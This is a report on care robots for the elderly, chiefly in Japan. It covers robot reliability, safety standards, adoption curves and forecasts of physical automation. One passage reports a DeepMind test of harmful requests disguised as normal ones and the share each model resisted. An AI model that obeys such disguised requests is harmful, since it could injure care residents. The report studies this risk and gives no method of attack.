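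The designer of the household tests thought that robots would need force sensing to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from Physical Intelligence, an American company, did both using only cameras, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. That is a good reason not to rule out lifting people for robots trained on demonstrations. But while a camera can show whether a key has gone in, it can't show how hard an arm is pressing on a hip under a blanket, which is the kind of pressure RIKEN's tactile sensors were meant to measure.

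### What robots could do by November 2026

Google DeepMind released its newest vision-language-action model on 10 November, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable. Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid called Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the overall job while another controlled the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, but adds that Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line.

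The gains on other tasks were large and uneven. For example, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All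 the models could walk the robot to a goal without moving a package in its way.

Astra also improved quickly on real robots. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt there. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt 143 times.

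Playground's figures show the same acceleration. By November, the best system succeeded at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, compared with 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, then improved sharply. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

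These tests contain little that resembles bodily care. The closest are probably those with soft objects and complicated contact, where success rates usually drop noticeably, according to 量子位. Spreading out a T-shirt is a step towards dressing someone, but it doesn't involve guiding a person's arm into the sleeve.

### A 4% failure rate in a nursing home

A home with 80 residents who each needed moving six times a day would have 480 transfers a day. If a robot did all of them and failed 4% of the time, as the Mercedes robot did with brackets, about 19 would go wrong every day.

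| Failure rate | Failures in this home |
|---|---|
| 4% | 19 a day |
| 1% | 5 a day |
| 0.1% | One every two days |
| 0.01% | One every three weeks |
| 0.001% | One every seven months |

According to Moravec, buyers of industrial robots wanted about six months between mistakes. To meet that standard in this home, a robot would need a failure rate close to the one in the bottom row, thousands of times lower than 4%.

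The 4% figure is not an estimate of how often a robot would fail to move a resident, though. Brackets are rigid and identical, so a robot that handles them well might fail far more often with people. A robot that drops a bracket can also pick up another, whereas a failed transfer could range from a robot stopping before it touches anyone to a resident on the floor with a broken hip.

Even a 4% failure rate would be little more than a nuisance if the failures were harmless. If moving a resident by hand takes two workers two minutes each, as in the earlier bed-to-wheelchair example, all 480 transfers take 32 hours of staff time a day. A robot working alone would still save about 29 of those hours, even if staff spent ten minutes on each failure freeing the robot and moving the resident by hand.

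But if even one failure in a hundred hurt someone, the home would have an injury about every five days, and it would have to put a worker beside the robot for every transfer. If each transfer took three minutes, the saving would fall from 29 hours to about 5. One worker using a hoist that stays at the bedside would also take three minutes under the same assumptions, but would save 8 hours. A robot that needs watching would therefore save less time than a hoist that is already on sale.

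To do better, the robot has to be reliable enough to work unsupervised, which is hard to prove. A robot that succeeds thirty times in a row, the maximum score on one XDOF task, could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%. To be 95% sure that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 transfers, a tester would need about 30,000 transfers without a failure. This home would take two months to do that many, with someone standing by throughout, and the test might have to start again after any change to the software.

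Human care workers also fail, so it is fair to compare a robot's failure rate with theirs. But care homes don't record how many transfers they do, so even if they counted the falls, they wouldn't know how often a transfer leads to one.

### Safety standards

The main international standard for robots in this role is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that assist a person physically, but excludes robots that count as medical devices. Manufacturers have to identify the hazards in their design, reduce them and tell users about any that remain. The 2014 edition left more complete numerical data for groups such as older people to later editions, so a designer could not use it to look up how hard a robot may safely press on a 90-year-old's ribs.

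Learned behaviour makes compliance harder. An engineer can inspect a programmed path and test its extremes, but a neural network may move the robot differently when the lighting changes. The usual remedy is a separate, simpler controller that caps force and speed regardless of the network's output. The force figures above suggest that a cap low enough to prevent any pain would also prevent lifting.

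*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, says that language models take a long time between commands, because of their reasoning and the internet connection, and may be less reliable than established robot systems. It predicts that developers will overcome both problems but says they matter most where safety is at stake. A robot holding a person would need a fast onboard controller to respond if the person's knees gave way.

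People can also trick robots that take spoken instructions into doing something dangerous. Alongside its November release, Google DeepMind published a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model, according to 凤凰网科技. The 99.5% is not a score for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms. In a nursing home, the more common problem would be a sincere request for help standing up from a resident who has forgotten that she can't stand.

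### Robots in care settings, 2025 and 2026

It helps to know what the robot did in any care demonstration, whether a person steered it remotely, and whether it touched a resident. A remote operator can make a robot look far more capable than it is. Remote operation also saves a care home no labour overall unless one operator can run several robots.

| Robot | Place and date | Task | Steered remotely? | Moved a resident's body? |
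|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIREC | Waseda University laboratory, Tokyo, February 2025 | Rolling a person onto their side | Described as AI-driven | No, a researcher played the patient |
| Alter-Ego | Hospital in Italy, June 2026 | Standing in for an absent doctor, bringing water, guiding patients | Partly, as the doctor's stand-in | No |
| Cinnamon | Japanese care company, from July 2026 | Assisting care staff | Unclear | Unclear |
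| Several, including humanoids | Shenzhen Nursing Home, China, August 2026 | Tai chi, poetry, chess, conversation | Unclear | No |

AIREC comes closest to bodily care. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes the 150-kg humanoid gently rolling a man over with one hand on his knee and the other on his shoulder, as care workers do to change a nappy or prevent bed sores. A photo caption in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser identifies the man as a researcher.

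Engineers from Waseda and the University of Tokyo have published some of the method for this kind of movement. Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues combined a fisheye camera with a depth camera so that a humanoid leaning over a bed could work out the position of the patient's whole body from close up. Their software models the posture mathematically from these measurements, plans a path for the arms to suit it, and times the movement of each arm. This deals with one of the difficulties described above, that every body lies differently, but not with a patient who resists.

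AIREC also competes with cheaper equipment. NTT DATA Institute of Management Consulting's *介護DXに係る研究開発を行うべき重点領域の調査* (2026), a review for Japan's medical research agency, found 212 trials of care equipment, most of them recent. The 14 trials of equipment for turning people in bed all used ordinary products or welfare aids, not devices that Japan classes as care technology. This equipment eased the work and reduced night-time tasks. The trials didn't adequately test its effect on residents' sleep or skin, so nobody knows whether it prevents bed sores as well as a worker does. To justify its price, a robot would have to prevent bed sores better than this equipment does.

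The tasks Waseda University wants AIREC to do by 2050 include helping people move, cleaning their bodies and feeding them.

The other robots in the table did work that needs little or no contact. The Italian robot is 1.2 metres tall, according to AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). In the Chinese home, Li, Chen and Yu saw one humanoid lead a small tai chi group while another robot played Chinese chess with a resident. Their article, *How large is China's companion robot market?* (2026), appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

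Cinnamon, a humanoid made by the Tokyo start-up Donut Robotics, is the most commercial of these projects. Charm Care, a listed company that runs private homes for older people, is buying 300 million yen of Donut Robotics shares. The two firms have been experimenting since July 2026, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). An investment by a care operator is better evidence of demand than a research grant, but the release gives no indication that Cinnamon can lift anyone.

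Germany has similar projects. Euronews' *Emma y Willi* (2026) reports on two robots that help older people there. Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* describes a plan to adapt an existing robot, Workerbot9, to support nursing staff and entertain patients. The Berlin hospital Charité and the research institute Fraunhofer IPA are involved in the plan.

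### Jobs that don't involve touching anyone

The optimists' best argument is that robots could take over chores that care workers now do, such as carrying laundry, clearing tables, fetching things and tidying rooms. This would give the workers more time for residents without a robot having to touch anyone, and a mistake would usually do no more harm than breaking a plate. Homes can already separate these chores from the rest of the work. In Japan, most providers that employ care assistants have them clean, tidy and change beds. Robots are also improving so fast that a weak result in November 2026 may be a poor guide to what they can do a year later.

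Results so far show that jobs that don't involve touching a person aren't necessarily easy for robots. This table matches some care-home jobs with the most similar recent test. The figures for the floor and the rubbish bag are for the model DeepMind released in July and come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Job in a care home | Nearest test | Result |
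|---|---|---|
| Bringing someone a cup | Taking a hanging mug down and putting it on a table | 75% |
| Sweeping up | Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 52% |
| Picking up dropped things | Humanoid picking objects up from the floor | 46% |
| Taking out rubbish | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Washing up | Putting a dish in a dishwasher rack (simulated) | 5 dishes in 90 attempts, all models together |
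| Laundry | Putting clothes into a washing machine (simulated) | No model got a single item in |

Shigeki Sugano, the Waseda professor who leads the AIREC project, is also cautious about housework. In *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, he calls cooking and cleaning the way people do them a "super-hard task in robotics". He notes that dedicated machines can do such jobs, but by solving a different problem. A dishwasher, for example, doesn't need hands. Few Japanese homes have even the simple machines that carry meals or clean floors, so a humanoid that could do both would face some of the same obstacles. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) shows that one robot can already be useful in a private home, but describes home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as "still mostly a pipe dream".

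Running costs are another obstacle. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, an article for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model chose the right object 90% of the time on the harder test, compared with 30% for conventional software, but each attempt cost about $5. That is roughly 700 yen, or the cost of about 18 minutes of a Japanese care worker's time, and a worker can fetch a cup in two minutes. AI models have tended to get cheaper quickly, so cost may be the least lasting of these obstacles.

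Robots could help with lifting by moving the equipment, which involves no contact with the resident. In the earlier example, a worker with a mobile lifting machine spent half the time fetching it and putting it away. A machine that drove itself to the bedside and back would save that time, and the worker would still handle the resident. NTT DATA Institute of Management Consulting found that free-standing lifting machines reduced both the number of staff and the time per transfer in trials, but that homes struggled with storage, charging, room layouts and set-up time. A self-driving machine would ease some of these problems. It would only need to find its way along a corridor and stop in the right place, which robots do far more reliably than they handle people.

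Developers may not make robots for bodily care a priority, because most of their customers want robots for other work. In a Reuters survey of 220 Japanese companies, reported in Aaj TV's *One in three Japan firms using or considering AI robots* (2026), 4% used AI robots, 5% planned to and 25% were considering it. Among those three groups, 71% wanted the robots for manufacturing and 11% for customer-facing services.

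## What does eldercare imply for forecasts of physical automation?

The record of care robots is a good reason to expect a long deployment lag, at least in workplaces that resemble care homes, but a much weaker reason to expect a long capability lag. If adoption continues at its recent pace, monitoring devices will reach 90% of Japanese residential providers around 2034 or 2035, more than 20 years after the government began promoting them, although they have worked well enough for most of that time.

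### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of physical automation differ by decades, partly because forecasters predict different things. Some predict when robots will be able to do a job, others predict how many robots factories could build, and others predict when most employers will use them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is a prominent sceptic. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people confuse the speed of research news with the speed of adoption. He writes that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware needs longer. A technology reshapes the world economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving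 car on a German motorway in 1987. Almost 40 years later, the leading American robotaxi company, Waymo, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

Brooks also predicted in 2018 that nobody would deploy a robot that physically helps older people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he declared the prediction correct about 18 months early, because he had yet to see a demonstration that works "again and again" for even one of those tasks. He now thinks deployment will come much later than 2028. In 2018 he had expected research funders to respond to population ageing, and they didn't.

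A "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right than a prediction of a specific date, and Brooks scores his own predictions. He also chooses his examples. Smartphones spread quickly, reaching most adults in rich countries within about ten years of the first iPhone, though buying a phone doesn't require an employer to reorganise anything. When a reader suggested that adoption cycles are getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. His reply gives no reason to rule out an exception, but his eldercare forecast has held up so far.

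*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates how many humanoid robots the world could build if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing, so the trend is a poor guide to demand for useful robots. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint, and the current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

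These are conditional estimates of supply, and they leave out robots that help build other robots. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill focus on that process in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call it the industrial explosion and divide it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, "autonomous replicators", robots and factories that can make more of themselves, take over. The third is manufacturing with atomic precision. They discuss a case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would impose.

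Forecasts of physical automation depend heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16,000 humanoids, it takes 19 doublings to reach one for every person on Earth. That is 19 years if the number doubles every year and about four months if it doubles every week. Weekly doubling would need a production process that doesn't exist yet, so the disagreement with Brooks is mostly about whether robots will learn to build robots rather than how quickly existing employers buy new equipment.

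Surveys of AI researchers give later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* summarises them as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. "Feasible" refers to capability, so a machine that could do every care task in 2048 might still be rare in care homes ten years later.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017) describes a survey of 352 AI researchers, who expected AI to be able to do all human tasks by 2051 but all human jobs only by 2136. A job is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Because they are 85 years apart, neither deserves much weight by itself.

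Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. In 2023, AI experts estimated that robots could do 39% of domestic tasks by 2033, according to The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023). The figure averages 17 tasks, and grocery shopping was among those the experts were most confident about. Online ordering and a delivery driver already cover most of that job without a robot, so the forecast could come true with less physical automation than it seems to require.

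### Mental work has moved faster than forecasters expected

The researchers in the 2017 survey thought rote, mechanical tasks were the most likely to be automated within ten years, and that writing books and doing high-level mathematics would take longer. Moravec's paradox would have been a better guide, since nearly ten years later care workers still lift residents by hand, even though AI systems prove research-level theorems.

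Forecasters still underestimate the speed of mental automation. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, successful forecasters and members of the public to predict progress on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The benchmark measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

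METR measures what a model can do, whereas the Japanese surveys count what providers have bought, so the difference between METR's result and the adoption figures for care robots isn't the physical automation lag. Comparing capability in both domains is fairer, and it shows a narrower gap. The same language models that write software also doubled their success rate on one set of real-robot tasks within two months in autumn 2026. Mental automation has also taken time to deploy in Japanese care, where fewer than one in ten providers had generative AI tools in late 2025.

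The institute's panel also shows how easily the debate can leave out physical work. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers only mainly non-physical occupations. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expects it in 2050. By that definition, AGI could arrive while machines still do almost none of the washing and dressing in nursing homes.

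### Japan's 2015 goals for 2020

Eggleston and colleagues describe two of the care goals in the "Robot Strategy" that a body within the Japanese cabinet published in 2015. One was to raise the share of people who want to use robots when providing care from 60% to 80%. The other was to lower care workers' risk of back pain by using robots to move people.

Neither goal specified a number of robots. The first concerned attitudes, so Japan could have met it without installing any. Later surveys asked different questions of different people, so they can't show whether the share reached 80%.

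The second goal is easier to assess because it depended on homes having the robots. Transfer aids were in 7.7% of nursing homes in 2017 and 15.8% of residential providers in 2025, which suggests roughly 10% in 2020. In January 2020, 87.6% of the nursing home managers whom Eggleston and colleagues surveyed agreed that free-standing transfer robots reduce the physical burden on staff. Even if they were right, the robots can't have met the goal for most care workers by 2020, because about nine in ten homes had no transfer aids.

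The need for robots persisted. More than a decade ago, officials projected a shortage of about 380,000 care workers by 2025, and the current projection is 570,000 by 2040. Eggleston and colleagues cite a review that found publications on robots for health services increased more than fivefold between 2011 and 2021, but found few studies in which the technology consistently reduced support staff's workload. This fits Brooks's point that research and adoption proceed at different speeds.

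Other forecasts of physical automation have also been too early. Moravec's universal robot did not arrive in 2010, and the Danish municipalities reached their 2017 savings target only with the help of an estimate. Targets are a biased sample of forecasts, because officials set them partly to motivate people and few ministries publish pessimistic ones. These misses are a reason to discount the next target, such as the 20% cut in care hours by 2040, but a weaker reason to discount forecasts from people with nothing to promote.

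### Extending the adoption curves

A technology often spreads along an S-curve. Few workplaces have it at first, growth is fastest when about half have it, and then growth slows as the remaining buyers run out. The standard version is the logistic curve, which is easiest to extend using odds, meaning the number of providers that have the device for each one that doesn't. If the curve's ceiling is 100%, the odds grow by the same percentage every year.

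The table uses the rates from Eggleston and colleagues for 2017 and from the health ministry for fiscal 2022 and 2025.

| Step | Monitoring devices | Transfer aids |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 30.0% in 2022 | 7.7% in 2017 |
| Starting odds | 30.0 ÷ 70.0 = 0.429 | 7.7 ÷ 92.3 = 0.083 |
| Latest rate | 47.2% in 2025 | 15.8% in 2025 |
| Latest odds | 47.2 ÷ 52.8 = 0.894 | 15.8 ÷ 84.2 = 0.188 |
| Growth in odds | 2.09 times in 3 years | 2.25 times in 8 years |
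| Growth per year | 1.278 times | 1.107 times |
| Level to reach | 90%, or odds of 9 | 50%, or odds of 1 |
| Growth still needed | 9 ÷ 0.894 = 10.1 times | 1 ÷ 0.188 = 5.3 times |
| Years needed | ln 10.1 ÷ ln 1.278 = 9.4 | ln 5.3 ÷ ln 1.107 = 16.5 |
| Date | 2034 or 2035 | 2041 or 2042 |

At these speeds, monitoring devices would take about 18 years to go from 10% of providers to 90%, and transfer aids would take about 43. The figure for monitoring is close to Brooks's 20 years for software, which makes sense because a bed sensor is cheap hardware that mostly sends data to a program.

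The monitoring forecast holds up under some simple checks. The 2017 rate of 14.9% and the 2022 rate imply that the odds grew by about 20% a year. Extending that curve in 2022 would have given 42% for 2025, five points too low. At the average growth in the odds from 2017 to 2025, the rate would reach 90% in 2036 or 2037. But the 2017 figure comes from a different mix of homes. Installation dates imply a rate of 16% to 18% at the end of 2020, and a curve starting there reaches 90% in about 2033.

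All these dates refer to having at least one device. At most about 15% of residential providers could monitor every resident in 2025, roughly the share of nursing homes that had any monitoring device in 2017. Full coverage therefore lags the first purchase by at least eight years. If it spreads as first purchases did, half of providers will have it in the mid-2030s and 90% in the early 2040s.

The transfer aid forecast is much less reliable. It is based on only two points, which a curve of this kind always fits perfectly, so there's no way to test it. The 2025 figure also counts sling lifts, unlike the 2017 one. Leaving out every provider that has a sling lift would lower the 2025 figure to about 6%. Some of those providers also have other aids, so the comparable figure is higher than that, but it might not be above the 7.7% of 2017. If it isn't, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%.

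Abandonment also delays the date. About 13% of residential providers still use a transfer aid. If the 2017 figure also measured current use, the curve does not reach 50% until the early 2050s.

Both curves are based on the assumption that every provider will eventually want the device. That is plausible for monitoring but doubtful for lifting, because some small homes have few residents who can't stand. Extrapolation also can't account for a better machine or a new rule, such as the subsidy condition that sped up the online exchange of care plans. A robot that lifted people safely without a worker beside it would probably also cause transfer aid adoption to depart from its trend, because homes would be buying a different product.

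### Care is harder to automate than much physical work

Frail people are unusually difficult to handle, which is the strongest reason not to generalise from care, but robots are also limited at many other tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rated how well robots could do 14 tasks, none of which involved lifting or washing a person. Seven were at an early stage of research or had significant limits even in the laboratory. Only two had reached full commercial deployment by February 2026: underwater navigation, and picking and placing items of different weight and fragility, which warehouse robots do successfully more than 99% of the time.

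Warehouses suit robots because the owner can design the building around them and keep people out. Amazon has installed more than a million robotic units, although most have limited autonomy. A robot arm that can't handle an item alerts a person, and the item waits. Rivière and Denain describe robots that folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial laundry clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate. Laundries like these could adopt robots far more quickly than nursing homes.

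Manufacturers seem to agree. The Chinese company Agibot, which shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, expects to sell them first to factories, logistics firms and shops, and only later to homes, according to Koetsier's *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Says Tipping Point Is Near*. It reasons that work in these businesses is repetitive and that buyers can measure their return. Agibot has an interest in predicting a boom, but no obvious interest in predicting that factories will come before homes.

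The difficulty of handling frail people can't explain why cleaning and meal-carrying robots, which never touch a resident, are even rarer in Japanese care than transfer aids. A care home is a small workplace where the same few people do many different jobs in rooms that other people live in, and a machine that does one of those jobs saves only a few minutes at a time. Restaurants, small hotels, schools and building sites have some of the same features. The lag in eldercare probably overstates the lag in warehouses and factories by a lot, and the lag in these workplaces by much less.

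### Japan had more reason than most to hurry

Working devices might spread even more slowly in other countries and sectors than care robots did in Japan, which had a severe shortage of care workers, subsidies in most prefectures and a government that was keen on the machines. Few countries have all of these, and few sectors have a ministry paying most of the price of new equipment.

But Japan's prices and staffing rules gave nursing homes little reason to save labour, as the comparison with Danish hoists suggests. Even without a subsidy, a private employer who can cut the wage bill or sell more has a stronger motive to automate than a full nursing home with fixed prices. Japan therefore had strong political will but weak commercial incentives, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

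The two corrections apply mostly to different lags, so they don't simply cancel out. Frail people are difficult to handle, which makes the capability lag longer in care than in other work. The deployment lag depends on subsidies, prices and political will. Someone forecasting warehouse automation might reasonably shorten both lags, while someone forecasting hospital automation in a country without subsidies should keep the capability lag and perhaps lengthen the deployment lag.

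### The devices in the surveys did not learn

Almost none of the machines that Japanese homes bought could learn a new task. A bed sensor sold in 2017 did the same thing in 2025, apart from software updates. The surveys therefore measure how fast homes adopt machines with fixed abilities, and provide hardly any evidence about the rate at which learning machines improve.

Older research robots provide a little evidence about capability. RIKEN's robot could lift a volunteer in 2011, and in 2025 the best-known AI care robot was turning a researcher over in a laboratory. That is slow progress for 14 years, but engineers had to program the first robot's movements in advance, and the methods behind the second are only a few years old. The large gains in robot control during autumn 2026 are better evidence about the next few years than anything in the history of eldercare robots.

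Learning could also shorten the deployment lag, which is the best argument against extrapolating from the care figures. Many homes left machines idle because each one did a single job, had to be fetched and suited only some residents. A robot that moved itself, adapted to each resident and did other chores between lifts would avoid all three problems. But it wouldn't change the prices the government sets, legal staffing minimums or who pays when a robot injures someone.

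Eldercare also has something like Davidson and MacAskill's first phase, in which AI directs human labour. Monitoring devices already show night staff which rooms to visit, and headsets and record software help them divide the work. The health ministry's time studies suggest that sensors and software together save around 2% of a care home's staff hours. An AI that could plan a whole shift could save more than today's cruder tools. But care workers spend much of their time on jobs that someone must do by hand, and better instructions can't remove those.

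Eldercare has much less bearing on the later phases. A company that builds a new factory around robots doesn't need to persuade an existing workforce, adapt old buildings or wait for thousands of small buyers. If robots can build robots, their owners could expand production enormously while care home staff still lift people by hand. Slow adoption in care is evidence about when most existing jobs will change, but it should barely affect estimates of an industrial explosion.

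Production won't limit the automation of care for long either. Japan has about 12,700 special nursing homes and geriatric health facilities. Giving each one ten humanoids would take about 127,000 machines, or 4% to 8% of a year's output at the rate Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Factories and warehouses might outbid care homes for the robots at first.

### How much to update

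Suppose a forecaster initially gives a useful physical device a 50% chance of reaching half of the relevant workplaces within ten years of its introduction. Monitoring devices will have taken about 14 years to reach that share, from the government's first list in 2012 to around 2026. That result is perhaps three times as likely if adoption is usually slow as if it is usually fast, so the forecaster should lower the estimate to 25% for care homes and similar workplaces.

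The ratio of three is a judgement. The sensors save little time, so some of the delay was a sensible choice by the homes, and a ratio above three would be hard to defend. For factories and warehouses, a ratio of about 1.5 seems more reasonable, which lowers the 50% to 40%.

The capability lag justifies a much smaller change. If a forecaster gives even odds that a robot will be able to lift frail people reliably by some date, the care record might justify a likelihood ratio of 1.2 against this, which lowers the estimate to about 45%. Results from robots that learn could easily outweigh this adjustment.

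This table adds the two lags to show when half of Japanese care homes would have a machine that can lift residents on its own, depending on when it first goes on sale and how fast it spreads. Counting from 2012, monitoring devices take about 14 years to reach half of providers, and transfer aids take about 30 on the curve above.

| First on sale | Spreads twice as fast as monitoring | As fast as monitoring | As fast as transfer aids |
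|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2035 | 2042 | 2058 |
| 2032 | 2039 | 2046 | 2062 |
| 2040 | 2047 | 2054 | 2070 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for a robot that works alone, since much of the trouble with transfer aids is that a worker has to fetch and operate them. The first column could be too slow for a machine that did a large part of a care worker's job, because a home would gain far more from it than from a sensor. Even so, a forecaster who is certain the robot will be on sale in 2028 faces a range of more than 20 years.

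Price may not be what slows adoption. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give a 74% chance that before 2030 a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000, or about 2.8 million yen. That is less than Japanese providers paid on average for a bathing machine, and about a quarter of residential providers have one.

### Observations that would change the estimates

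The next official adoption figures will test the curves. If the trends continue, about 65% of residential providers will have a monitoring device in 2028, and about 20% will have a transfer aid. If monitoring stayed near 55%, that would mean its curve has a ceiling well below 100%. If transfer aids passed 30%, adoption would have grown faster than the trend, and the ministry's data on device types would be needed to tell whether homes were buying robots or more sling lifts.

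Brooks has named a useful test of capability: a robot that physically helps people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. If one is in regular use with real residents before the end of 2028, the capability lag in care is far shorter than he thinks. A robot that did even one of these tasks thousands of times without a worker standing by would greatly surprise him and would justify moving the dates in the table several years earlier.

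Other kinds of work will give earlier signals than eldercare. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expect robots to do so without help in August 2030, though only 19 people have made forecasts. Rivière and Denain rated robots as having significant limits in the laboratory at connecting the cables inside a computer. A robot that could do this in 2027 would suggest that contact-heavy work in general is being automated faster than expected, although eldercare robots must also handle people who move and react to touch.

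Cleaning robots are the most informative machines for forecasting deployment, because they already work and, since they don't touch anyone, face none of the safety problems of lifting. If fewer than one in ten care providers still use them in 2030 despite falling prices, the long deployment lag in care has little to do with the difficulty of handling people's bodies or the limits of AI, and we should expect a similar lag in hotels and schools. If they instead spread quickly once they can also empty bins and carry laundry, the main obstacle was that earlier machines did too few tasks, and the record since 2012 is a poor guide to future adoption.

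## Who gains and who loses from care robots?

Large nursing homes have gained the most from care robots so far, and their staff report less strain. Family carers and people who rely on home-help services have gained very little. The evidence on pay is weak, but it includes one bad result for nurses, which the researchers announced in 2021 and moved to an appendix in 2026.

This table separates what researchers have measured from what people predict.

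| Group | Measured so far | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | Less reported strain, more non-regular jobs | Higher pay if physical work becomes scarce |
| Nurses | Lower monthly pay in one fragile estimate | Fewer night shifts |
| Migrant workers | More of them in homes with robots, probably for other reasons | Less skilled work alongside machines |
| Residents | Fewer restraints and bed sores in homes that added robots | Better sleep and more privacy, or less human contact |
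| Family carers | Almost nothing | Help with lifting and night-time checks |
| Providers | More devices and larger payments for big homes | Small providers fall further behind |

### Less strain and more flexible contracts

Managers are more enthusiastic about the devices than the people who use them. In the January 2020 survey of managers, 72% agreed that monitoring devices relieve mental stress. Eggleston and colleagues also cite a government survey of workers who had used the devices. Of these workers, 42% said the devices reduced psychological burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. The questions differed, which may explain part of the gap. But most of the evidence on strain comes from managers, who chose the devices.

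Care robots have reduced the strain on staff without giving them much more time off. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports a survey of 935 special nursing homes by the Welfare and Medical Service Agency, a public body that lends to care homes. Of the 395 homes that answered about the effects of care robots, 82.8% said staff had a lighter burden, but only 11.6% reported that staff did less overtime or found it easier to take leave.

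The extra jobs that Eggleston and colleagues linked to robots were all non-regular, and non-regular jobs pay much less per hour. In their 2017 data, non-regular care workers earned 965 yen an hour, while regular ones earned about 281,000 yen a month. That is roughly 1,700 yen an hour for a 165-hour month, although the monthly figure may include allowances for nights and overtime.

In the 2021 version of the study, the researchers note that more than 60% of non-regular nurses and care workers in special nursing homes did not want to become regular employees. Women in a national labour survey mainly said that flexible hours let them combine paid work with housework, childcare and looking after relatives. Flexible jobs benefit these women, but they might choose differently if someone else did more of the work at home.

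Some full-time jobs may have disappeared as the flexible ones grew. According to ITIF's summary of the later surveys by Lee and colleagues, the number of full-time care workers fell by 3%, even though total employment rose. In a home with 30 full-time care workers, that is about one post.

### The disappearing pay cut

In the abstract of their 2021 version, Eggleston and colleagues estimated that robots cut the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22%. The abstract and main results of their May 2026 version leave this out, but an appendix table has a similar estimate, that having a robot lowers nurses' monthly pay by about 24%, with a margin of error from 12% to 33%. The journal article of August 2026 has no estimate of the effect on pay, and the researchers conclude in its abstract that robots "do not necessarily harm workers". They don't explain the change in either 2026 version.

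There are good reasons to doubt the result. Like the estimate of 26% more staff, it comes from the subsidy comparison and scales up a small difference between prefectures, here about 2.4%. In the raw data, nurses at homes with robots earned slightly more than other nurses, though that difference could be chance.

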